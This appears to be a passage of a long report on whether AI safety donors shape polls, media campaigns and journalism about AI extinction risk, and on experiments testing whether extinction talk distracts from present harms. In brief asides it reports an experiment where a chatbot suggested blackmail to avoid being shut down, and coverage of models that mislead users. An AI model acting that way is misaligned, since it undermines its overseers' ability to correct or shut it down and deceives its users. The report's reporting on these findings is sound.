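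The comparison is weak evidence that the institute's question wasn't slanted, because the two polls asked different things. Quinnipiac's respondents only had to think that the government should do more, while the institute's had to support *slow* and *heavy* regulation, a stronger demand that ought to attract fewer people. The institute's preamble might therefore have raised support by several points without the comparison revealing it. The comparison also assumes that opinion moved steadily, but it could have jumped after a single news story. The samples differ too, since Quinnipiac's interviewers telephone random numbers while Bryson Gillette used text messages and a panel, and a margin of error doesn't account for the kinds of people who don't respond to each method.

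Other surveys produce similar figures. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 68% in the center's summer survey. YouGov found that 75% favoured more regulation. It is very unlikely that the safety-aligned groups produced this majority by slanting their questions.

General concern about AI doesn't seem to depend on the sponsor either. AIPI asked whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI after a long series of questions on weapons and loss of control, and 56% were more concerned while 18% were more excited. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) put a similar question to 5,023 adults near the start of its AI questions, after a one-sentence definition that mentioned speech and picture recognition. In that poll, 50% were more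 concerned and 10% were more excited. Among people who took a side, 76% of AIPI's respondents were concerned, compared with 83% of Pew's. The polls were a year apart and AIPI surveyed only likely voters, but its earlier questions don't seem to have made respondents unusually concerned.

Extinction is where the defence weakens. Estimates of how many people take it seriously range from a few percent to two-thirds:

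| Pollster and date | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Pick the likeliest cause of extinction from a list | 4% picked AI |
| Pew, 2025 | Give, in their own words, the main reason they rate AI's risks as high | 9% of this group mentioned AI taking over |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Judge the chance that AI causes extinction within 10 years | 9% thought it at least moderately likely |
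| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Judge the same chance over 50 years | 22% |
| The Argument, 2026 | Judge whether AI is likely to cause extinction | 27% |
| YouGov, 2026 | State their concern that AI will end the human race | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Judge whether possible extinction is a reason not to build superhuman AI | 66% called it a good reason |

Polls from safety-aligned sponsors produced both the lowest and the highest figures, so the form of the question matters more than who paid for the poll. More people endorse the danger when the question makes it easier to do so. For example, respondents can call extinction a good reason not to build something without believing it will happen.

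Few people mention AI takeover or extinction unprompted. Pew put its open question only to the 57% of the public who rated the risks of AI as high or very high. Of those, 9% mentioned a takeover, which is about one in twenty of all adults. The Existential Risk Observatory, whose message testing Weiss-Blatt criticised, asked people to name three possible causes of human extinction by 2100 in their own words. About 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI, according to the EA Forum. A safety-aligned group had no obvious reason to choose an open question that produced such low figures.

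The finding that people worry about AI whoever asks them is good evidence that safety-aligned polls did not invent public unease, but it does little to rebut the narrower charge that these polls present that unease as fear of superintelligence. Someone who wants more regulation because of deepfakes adds to the majority for regulation in every poll, and a campaigner can then cite that majority alongside a demand for a halt. AIPI's second question on the ban suggests how far support for regulation can differ from support for a halt, although "more powerful than today's" covers much more than superhuman AI.

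Poll results also depend on timing. The Future of Life Institute cites YouGov's March 2025 finding that 37% of respondents were concerned about AI ending the human race. YouGov's figure was eight points higher a year later. A sponsor can change a result by that much through its choice of when to ask.

### The survey of AI researchers

The most disputed survey in this area is the AI Impacts poll of researchers. In October 2023 the group questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Headlines reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but that figure was the median guess for a category that covered both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Campaigners and journalists still show such figures to the public as evidence of what experts think, so the survey is relevant to arguments about public engagement.

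The critics were right about the funding. Grace and colleagues disclose that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the work, and they thank Tallinn and Tegmark, among many others, for their help. Weiss-Blatt told Scientific American that more people were reconsidering whether effective altruism should set the agenda for AI. Grace replied that she could hardly deny being an effective altruist, but that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. She also said that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought.

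Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume that someone will build machines able to outperform people at every task. He thought almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. On the question with that assumption, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Grace and colleagues also gave random groups three questions that asked more directly about extinction or disempowerment, and between 41% and 51% gave a chance that high. The assumption therefore doesn't seem to have inflated the answers. But all four questions mention extinction, so the comparison can't show what researchers would have said if the questions hadn't mentioned it.

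Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it, because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. One of the three direct questions did specify a cause, people's inability to control advanced AI. That question got the highest figure, 51%, compared with 47% for the general question about AI causing the same outcome. This is odd, since a disaster from one cause can't be more likely than a disaster from any cause. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap may be chance. But naming a cause can make a danger easier to imagine, so the detail van Erven wanted might have produced a more alarming figure.

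Only 15% of the invited researchers responded. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, suspected that junior people and those eager to be heard were more likely to respond, and complained that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Grace and colleagues had tried to limit this self-selection by paying participants and revealing little about the content in advance. Only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, which makes it unlikely that committed campaigners dominated. Grace and colleagues don't have as good an answer to the complaint about conferences. Adding ones on fairness and ethics would have been easy, and the researchers who attend them are the most likely to object to the survey's emphasis.

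The questionnaire was broader than its publicity, and its results could have supported headlines about present harms. When asked about eleven worrying scenarios over thirty years, 86% of researchers said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality. Another question asked whether society should give AI safety research more priority, and half the respondents saw a version with an extra example about biased AI. The example made no difference to the answers, and 70% of all respondents wanted more priority for such research.

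The survey's age is now a serious limitation. The researchers answered in October 2023, so anyone who quotes them in late 2026 as "what experts think" is describing opinions about much weaker systems.

### The same complaint about other sponsors

Opponents of regulation also find slanted questions in polls unconnected to effective altruism. In March 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an industry-friendly think tank, attacked a survey by Blue Rose Research. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* calls the survey a messaging document for the Democratic Party and says its last slide identifies the rhetoric that wins Democrats the most support.

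Several of ITIF's objections are sound. Respondents had to choose between helping American workers and letting technology companies profit "while eliminating jobs", which leaves out anyone who thinks new technology could benefit both. They agreed that the economy was "rigged for the elite" after reading a description of it in those words. They also saw a test advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis. The objection to forced choices also applies to the Future of Life Institute's two bundled statements.

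ITIF is less convincing on superintelligence. It complains that Blue Rose led with the 69% who thought a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and buried an almost even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI's future. The choice of headline is open to criticism. But ITIF also dismisses superintelligence as science fiction. Companies such as Meta and OpenAI have said they intend to build it, so pollsters have good reason to ask about it. ITIF would have preferred a poll about the "frankly poor job" that governments do of helping workers who lose their jobs to technology, but that question is also leading.

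## What do safety-funded media and awareness campaigns tell the public?

ControlAI, a British non-profit, tells the public that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity and that governments should ban it, and it deliberately says little else. Other safety-funded media cover a wider range of topics. The Future of Life Institute's largest recent advertising campaign is about jobs, children and human dignity, and reporters on a fellowship that safety-aligned donors help fund have written mostly about present harms.

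Media and awareness campaigns inform or persuade people without asking them to deliberate. A campaigner may argue for one side, provided the audience can tell who is arguing. An assembly organiser who biased the programme would be at fault even if every speaker's funder were named. Journalism is a harder case because readers know that editors choose which stories to run, but don't expect a donor with an interest in the subject to be paying the reporter.

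### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI fits the critics' description better than any organiser of an assembly or poll. Its leaders Miotti, Amadori and Alfour tell potential donors in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that in public "we solely focus on extinction risk from ASI" (artificial superintelligence). ControlAI counts staff time spent promoting "job loss", "AI ethics" or "autonomous weapons" as a failure. The group once campaigned against deepfakes, and its leaders still want laws against them, but it has worked only on extinction since the end of 2024.

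They argue that a ban would require countries to give up economic and military advantages, so governments would settle for half-measures unless the public believed that survival was at stake. A vague dislike of AI wouldn't be enough. This reasoning is public, so critics can quote it directly. But it isn't evidence of crowding out, because a group can leave a subject to others without pushing it off the agenda, as a cancer charity does with heart disease.

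ControlAI reaches most of its viewers through other people's channels. By early 2026 it had worked with online creators on 14 videos, some paid and some free. Those creators have more than 20 million subscribers combined, according to ControlAI (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (April 2026) reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of SciShow, a popular science series, drew 1.8 million. No figure for what ControlAI paid the creators has come to light, so outsiders can't calculate the cost per view.

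Some sponsored videos say bluntly that AI could kill people. One was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Another, made with the animation channel Rational Animations, follows AI from today's chatbots to systems with "God-like capabilities" and argues that these would pose a significant extinction risk. According to Rational Animations' *RA x ControlAI video*, one of the channel's writers wrote the script with ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, and ControlAI gave extensive feedback on the drafts, so the sponsor's view clearly shaped this video.

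A campaign can be open about its sponsor and still make inaccurate claims. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, says that top experts consider AI an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". This presumably refers to a 2023 statement in which prominent researchers and company heads called reducing the risk a global priority, alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Two dangers can both be priorities without being equally likely or equally bad. The Inquirer also reports that most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to the whole species.

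Someone who saw only the sponsored SciShow episode would have heard ControlAI's case from a trusted presenter without learning that he doubted it. The host, Hank Green, said afterwards that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", although he takes the opposing view seriously. He defended the episode as one of several perspectives he offers, and pointed to unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype. A hostile video, *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*, called the episode industry propaganda that distracts from disinformation and accountability. The "industry" label fits poorly, because ControlAI wants to outlaw what the leading AI companies are trying to build.

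### Advertisements about jobs and children

The Future of Life Institute took almost the opposite approach in Protect What's Human, a campaign it launched in five American states in February 2026. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, put the cost at up to $8 million, more than the institute spent on all media and outreach in 2025. About $1.2 million went to North Carolina, according to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what’s human* (2026).

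The two advertisements show children on bicycles, farmers in wheat fields and carpenters at work. The narration says that people have always had tools, but that these "never replaced the people who held them". The launch statement quotes Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, told Cardinal & Pine that AI poses risks to "the human race as a whole", but the campaign's message is about AI replacing people at work and at home.

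This counts against the claim that safety-aligned money always pushes extinction to the front. But it also invites a complaint Weiss-Blatt has made about effective altruists in general, that they recruit people with one concern to advance another. A parent who responds to the advertisement because of chatbots may not know that the sponsor also wants to prohibit superintelligence. The institute states that goal on its website, so the issue is emphasis more than concealment.

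### Training creators

The Inquirer reports that the institute has also funded 30 projects by video makers and planned to spend $100,000 a month on such work. Some of the videos that safety groups back cover how fast AI is improving or how existing systems misbehave, and don't mention extinction. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for creators in Berkeley, required 60% of their output to concern AI's effects on society, but a video about automation at work counted toward this share as much as one about catastrophe.

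In July 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute helped pay for nearly 60 creators to live rent-free in Berkeley for a month. They had to post a short video every day, on any subject they liked. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that the organisers worked hard to convince them that they needn't mention AI. One organiser said he would even encourage videos that argued against taking extinction seriously. The reporter watched hundreds of the creators' videos and saw none that made that argument.

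The organisers chose the creators, housed them and introduced them to well-known safety researchers, but don't seem to have told them what to say. People who already worried about extinction were probably more likely to apply. This resembles the influence that Cremer and Kemp described among academics, which doesn't require the funder to do anything. Not all the creators stuck to extinction. For example, one creator's video attacking misinformation about data centres' use of water got more than 6 million views.

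Like the sponsors, platforms encourage creators to emphasize alarming AI scenarios. Drew Spartz, who runs an AI safety channel, told the Frame fellows about his video on an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He said the video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found in Anthropic's paper, and that it then reached 10 million views.

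### The Tarbell fellowships

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which also publishes Transformer, pays reporters to spend nine months in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, Time, NBC News and The Guardian. It had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among the center's funders, along with several smaller donors that have no obvious connection to AI safety.

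The arrangement became controversial in late 2025, after a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute. Tani (2025) writes in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the story, not about its accuracy. NBC then added a disclosure. OpenAI's complaint was justified, because readers should have known of the connection from the start.

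The wider allegation came from the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The Examiner, a conservative outlet, reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Its examples fall under eight subjects:

- chatbots that may encourage self-harm or eating disorders
- the security of sensitive data
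- deepfakes and misinformation
- models that pursue their own ends and mislead users
- cheating
- bigotry in AI models
- distortion of the historical record
- data centres' use of energy

Only the fourth item comes close to being about loss of control, and none is about extinction. AlgorithmWatch could have commissioned most of these items. The review therefore supports the complaint by Sacks and his allies that the fellowship produces critical stories about AI, but not the claim that it puts extinction ahead of present harms.

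The Examiner also did not show that coverage had changed. A beat reporter hired to cover AI in 2025 would have written about many of the same subjects whoever paid the salary. Measuring the fellowship's effect would require comparing the fellows' stories with those of colleagues on the same desk, or a newsroom's output before and after a fellow arrived, and nobody appears to have done either. The fellowship may have changed the number of stories even if it didn't change their slant, since NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs.

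Tarbell says it keeps a strict firewall between its funding and the fellows' work, and never directs assignments or angles. Coefficient Giving says it plays no part in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media told Tani that the fellows answer to the newsroom's editors. He found that some of the fellows' stories were positive about AI or critical of Anthropic. Still, he thought editors should be warier of reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view. His own outlet, Semafor, had ended its placement after several weeks without publishing the fellow's work.

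These safeguards don't cover the selection of fellows, where Tarbell is most open to criticism. Tarbell says on its website that it judges applicants on journalism and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". Yet when it advertised the 2025 fellowship to effective altruists, it described ideal applicants as "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". For 2026, it wanted people "thinking deeply about the implications" of the technology. The new wording is better than the old, which resembles the early recruitment for the Horizon fellowships in Congress.

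Tarbell also gives experienced journalists reporting grants of $1,000 to $20,000, according to *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications* (Roush, 2026). The suggested subjects include company accountability, influence on AI policy and military uses. Creative Writing News describes the selection panel as independent. Most panel members come from outside Tarbell, including an editor at The Wall Street Journal, but one edits Tarbell's publication, Transformer.

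### The grant to The Argument

Open Philanthropy gave The Argument $1 million in June 2025 for journalism on "abundance, progress, and economic growth". The Examiner noted that the magazine then published pieces on suing AI companies and on ChatGPT's damage to learning, and a favourable review of a book predicting extinction. Readers can conclude very little from three articles without knowing how many the magazine published, and two of the three concern present harms. The grant's stated purpose isn't AI safety either. But the magazine later polled voters on extinction, and a note about the grant beside those results would have helped readers.

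### Who could tell who was paying?

| Project | How it appeared to its audience | What the audience could learn about the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's sponsored videos | Science or AI explainers with a sponsor | ControlAI's involvement was public |
| Protect What's Human | Political advertising | The Future of Life Institute launched it under its own name |
| July creator bootcamp | Creators' personal videos | The backer was public, but a casual viewer probably wouldn't have known |
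| NBC's story on OpenAI | Independent reporting | Nothing about the donor until OpenAI complained |
| Build American AI's influencer videos | Personal opinions, labelled as advertisements | Two influencers didn't name the advertiser |

Build American AI, which is on the opposite side from safety-aligned sponsors, is the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and OpenAI's president. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a hostile press release, reproduces parts of a WIRED investigation. According to those excerpts, an agency offered influencers $5,000 a video to warn about China's progress in AI, and supplied lines such as "I'm Team USA!!!"

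The sponsor behind the worst reported offer is unknown. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, reports that the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder turned down a large fee to warn that AI would destroy humanity. The lobbying firm that made the offer had written the script, picked the papers she should cite and specified how frightened she should look, but wouldn't tell her who was paying. Nobody has shown that a safety-aligned donor was behind the offer, but if one was, it would be the kind of deception critics suspect.

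People can also seem neutral when their funding suggests otherwise. Weiss-Blatt objects that the documentary *The AI Doc* places Tristan Harris midway between pessimists and enthusiasts, although his Center for Humane Technology received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for work on messaging about existential risk. The grant makes Harris a poor choice for the film's neutral voice, though it doesn't prove that he is insincere. An assembly that invited him as a moderate would need to mention the grant.

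### Could campaigns shape assemblies indirectly?

A campaign could influence an assembly without funding its organisers, by shaping what members believe before they arrive and which speakers they request. The forum post discussed earlier recommended public outreach partly for this reason.

ControlAI's own figures suggest that its effect so far has been modest. Miotti and colleagues expect the average person to need at least seven to ten exposures to remember each key message, and report roughly 200 million impressions to date. If all of these reached American adults, and everyone reached saw the same message seven times, about 29 million of the country's roughly 267 million adults would remember it. That is equivalent to six or seven members of an assembly of sixty. The real number is probably much lower, because ControlAI has several messages and also campaigns in other countries. It expects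 ten times as many impressions with the $50 million a year it is seeking, which would make the effect harder to dismiss.

People can remember a message without believing it. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, made a video on superintelligence that has more than 10 million views, according to the EA Forum. Its team writes in *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context's first two* that "we don't know how much impact we're having". Others have tried to rate such videos by multiplying minutes watched by scores for the audience and the message. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that minutes watched are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act.

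Polling doesn't settle the question either. Concern about extinction rose by eight points in YouGov's polling between 2025 and 2026, but AI was in the news throughout that period. The Seismic Foundation, a marketing group that works on AI safety, found that the public still ranked existential risk lowest among the concerns it tested. No assembly is known to have recorded which campaigns its members had seen. Organisers could ask members about this at recruitment and compare their answers with the speakers they later request.

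### The industry's spending

Over the same period, AI companies and investors have spent far more on politics than safety groups are known to have spent on these campaigns.

| Source of money | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, Protect What's Human | From February 2026 | Up to $8 million |
| Future of Life Institute, creator projects | Plan reported in April 2026 | $100,000 a month |
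| Leading the Future, raised or promised | August 2025 into 2026 | More than $140 million |
| Leading the Future and Public First, spent on primaries | 2026 | $50.7 million |
| AI companies and their leaders, political donations | Before the November 2026 elections | More than $180 million |

Leading the Future started with $100 million, according to Moore's *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (2025). Its later total, given in *The Influence Machine*, is about fifteen times the institute's $8 million and a year of its creator projects combined. The industry isn't united, however. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the rival network, Public First, wants tighter regulation and has $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The $180 million figure from the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) also includes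 Anthropic's money.

A bigger weakness of the comparison is that most of the industry's money went on candidates. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", and another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Neither slogan mentions AI. Sacks could also point out that Coefficient Giving alone gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025, although that figure covers far more than persuasion. The industry outspends the safety groups in elections, but nobody has a reliable total for what either side spends on changing public opinion about AI.

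The industry may have accidentally drawn attention to AI. The two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York and was running for Congress. He lost, but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Merve Hickok runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a group concerned with fairness and accountability. She objects to the money on both sides, so better labels on videos wouldn't resolve her complaint. She told The Inquirer that the money has polarised the field, leading politicians to either embrace or reject "AI safety", and that AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

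## Does hearing about extinction make people care less about present harms?

Hearing about extinction probably doesn't make people care less about present harms, on the evidence so far. In the largest test, people who had read headlines about AI threatening humanity's existence thought AI more capable of causing such a catastrophe, but they took its immediate harms about as seriously as people who had read nothing. But the test used only five headlines, which people read online. Nobody is known to have repeated it with members of a citizens' assembly, who may hear days of testimony and then have to choose what to recommend.

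### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, directly tested the critics' claim of distraction. Both are political scientists at the University of Zurich, and their work has no known safety-aligned funding. Hoes also doesn't seem to have wanted to vindicate people who fear extinction, since her social media post announcing the results called their concern "sci-fi doom" (quoted in the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*).

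Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the tone the same across groups, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times.

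Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they judged whether AI would cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked about likelihood (over the next ten years) and impact separately. In Study 3 they asked all three questions. The table shows how far the existential headlines moved average ratings.

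| What people rated | Scale | First test | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if none were true, three or four would pass the usual statistical test by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. Both increases for existential harm remained statistically significant after the correction, as did Study 1's increase for immediate harm. In that study, reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of immediate harm, which is the opposite of distraction.

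The last row contains the critics' best evidence. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, as one would expect if a biased hiring program looks minor beside the end of humanity. The drop narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). Study 3 found no drop, and its result is precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Averaged across the two studies, the fall is about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance and would be small even if real. The paper's title is therefore slightly too confident. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's press release, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

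Study 3 is also the only known replication, and all three experiments are more than two years old. Participants in June 2024 had not heard about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. Extinction headlines might be more believable now, and so might have a larger effect on concern about extinction or present harms.

### Whether the two worries compete in people's minds

Surveys that don't show people headlines suggest that those who worry about extinction usually worry about present harms too. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 400 American voters and 120 AI researchers about 18 risks. Both groups thought existential risks were less likely than the others but more damaging. Voters who thought financial meltdown was likely also tended to think catastrophe was likely. The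 Transformative Futures Institute, where several of the authors work, paid for the survey. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), people who feared that AI might become uncontrollable were also more concerned about misinformation. These findings are correlations, and some people may just worry about everything.

Some people do think extinction competes with other concerns, though. Rethink Priorities asked people why they disagreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The most common reason, which 36% gave, was that other priorities mattered more. If anything, their concern about other problems reduced their concern about extinction.

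Hoes and Gilardi's ratings can't detect this kind of competition very well, because a participant could give every risk the highest score. They also had participants rank the outcomes in the first two studies, which forces a choice, but their main analysis uses the ratings, and they dropped the rankings from Study 3. Their data are public, so a critic could check the rankings without running a new experiment.

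### Message tests by campaigners

Advocacy groups have since run tests of their own, mainly to find out which harms make people sign petitions or contact politicians. Extinction usually ranks last. These rankings don't show whether hearing about extinction reduces concern about other harms.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, tested three messages on each of six themes with Americans in October 2025. Each respondent saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored lower but still beat those about existential risk, so people didn't reject every message about large-scale disaster.

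Under this method, one message can win only if another loses. Each respondent also saw a typical message about three times, so everyone saw the extinction messages and there was no control group. Three messages per theme is also a small sample for judging a whole subject. One odd message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. It tested eleven arguments about AI, so around 300 people would have read each one. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post, gives some of the scores for willingness to act: 100 for environmental damage, 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. The scale seems to set the best argument at 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that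 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. In ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, Social Change Lab says anger was the emotion most closely tied to action, ahead of fear.

It is less clear who paid for the trial. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab asked for $52,750 to run message tests that AI safety campaigners could use. It listed nine recent funders, including the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund. The Climate Emergency Fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI, so at least one of Social Change Lab's funders had reason to welcome the result on the environment.

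Social Change Lab could have tested the distraction claim in the same study with little extra work, by asking the people who read about extinction how much they worried about biased algorithms and comparing their answers with everyone else's. The published accounts don't include such a comparison.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, whose members reacted to messages as they heard them. No sponsor has been identified. The most persuasive story began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then turned to the Hugging Face breach, and ended with future catastrophe. A campaigner who followed that order would use present harms to introduce future catastrophe, and so would have reason to keep the audience worried about both.

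These tests have annoyed people who are not worried about extinction. The AI researcher Andrew Ng writes in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that he respects anyone who sincerely fears extinction, but objects to groups that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. A safety-aligned group can therefore expect criticism whichever subject it chooses.

### What an hour with an advocate does

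An assembly member hears far more than five headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides the closest available measurement of longer exposure. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

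Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| How much people already knew about the subject | Number | Average change in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
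| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 points |

The pattern matters for assemblies because most people chosen by lottery know little about AI risk. Experts' views seem harder to change in either direction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that gave AI experts short articles on AI safety and found only a slight, inconclusive rise in concern.

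The Harvard survey had no comparison group, and its respondents had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree with him. Soares, the speaker, heads a safety-aligned organisation and co-wrote the paper, so he was helping to measure his own persuasiveness. The biggest gap for the question of crowding out is that the survey had no questions about bias, fraud or jobs. Kestin and Soares could show that the event raised concern about extinction, but not whether concern about anything else fell.

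Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, ran a smaller pilot in which people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about those risks and 80% more supportive of federal regulation. Self-reported changes like these tend to make the material look more effective than it was.

No known deliberative survey or citizens' assembly on AI has measured concern about both extinction and present harms before and after its sessions. Members of the People's Panel on AI became more hopeful as they learned, but they had heard little about extinction.

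### Concern can grow while an agenda stays the same length

Even if Hoes and Gilardi are right that hearing about extinction doesn't make people less concerned about present harms, a catastrophe-heavy briefing could still reduce the time an assembly spends on those harms. Suppose members rate the danger from faulty benefits software at 8 out of 10 and the danger from runaway AI at 4. If they divide twelve hours of discussion in proportion to their concern, the software gets eight hours. If a persuasive expert then leads them to raise their rating for runaway AI to 8, the software gets only six hours, even though they are as worried about it as before.

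Recommendations can also compete for time and attention. An assembly can add an eighth recommendation to a list of seven, but someone needs time to draft it, and officials may act only on the first two or three. A survey of how much these members cared about benefits software would not detect this effect.

The six-hour share may still be right. If the expert was right about the danger, the original eight hours were too many. An experiment can show that a briefing moved time from one subject to another, but whether the move was an improvement depends on how dangerous runaway AI is.

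Legislators also have limited attention, but they may respond to extinction warnings differently from the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that the public needs to hear about harms closer to home, yet it credits ControlAI's three-person team with using the extinction message to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. So the argument that scored worst with British adults may have worked rather well on British politicians. But *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee said apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

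*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, similarly treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Bristow and colleagues note that people on each side of the field disagree about how fixed those resources are. For example, a new donor who cares only about extinction may add money that bias research would never have received.

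### An experiment with two briefings

Running the same assembly with two different sets of briefing materials would settle the matter. Like the Belgian panel, a single assembly would be too small to split, and repeating it in person would be too expensive, so an online version is more realistic.

Organisers could recruit 600 people by lot and divide them at random into 60 groups of ten. Each group would spend ten hours learning, then answer the same neutral question: what, if anything, should government do about AI? Half the groups would spend five hours on loss of control and extinction, the other half would spend one, and both would spend the remaining time on present harms. A safety-aligned organisation could write the briefing for the five-hour version and its critics the briefing for the one-hour version, with each side checking the other's facts. Each facilitator would work with both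 kinds of group, so that a persuasive facilitator didn't favour one version.

| What to compare | What crowding out would look like |
|---|---|
| Ratings of each risk, before and after | Concern about present harms falls further, or rises less, in the groups that heard more about extinction |
| 100 points that each member divides among ten problems | Those groups give present harms a smaller share |
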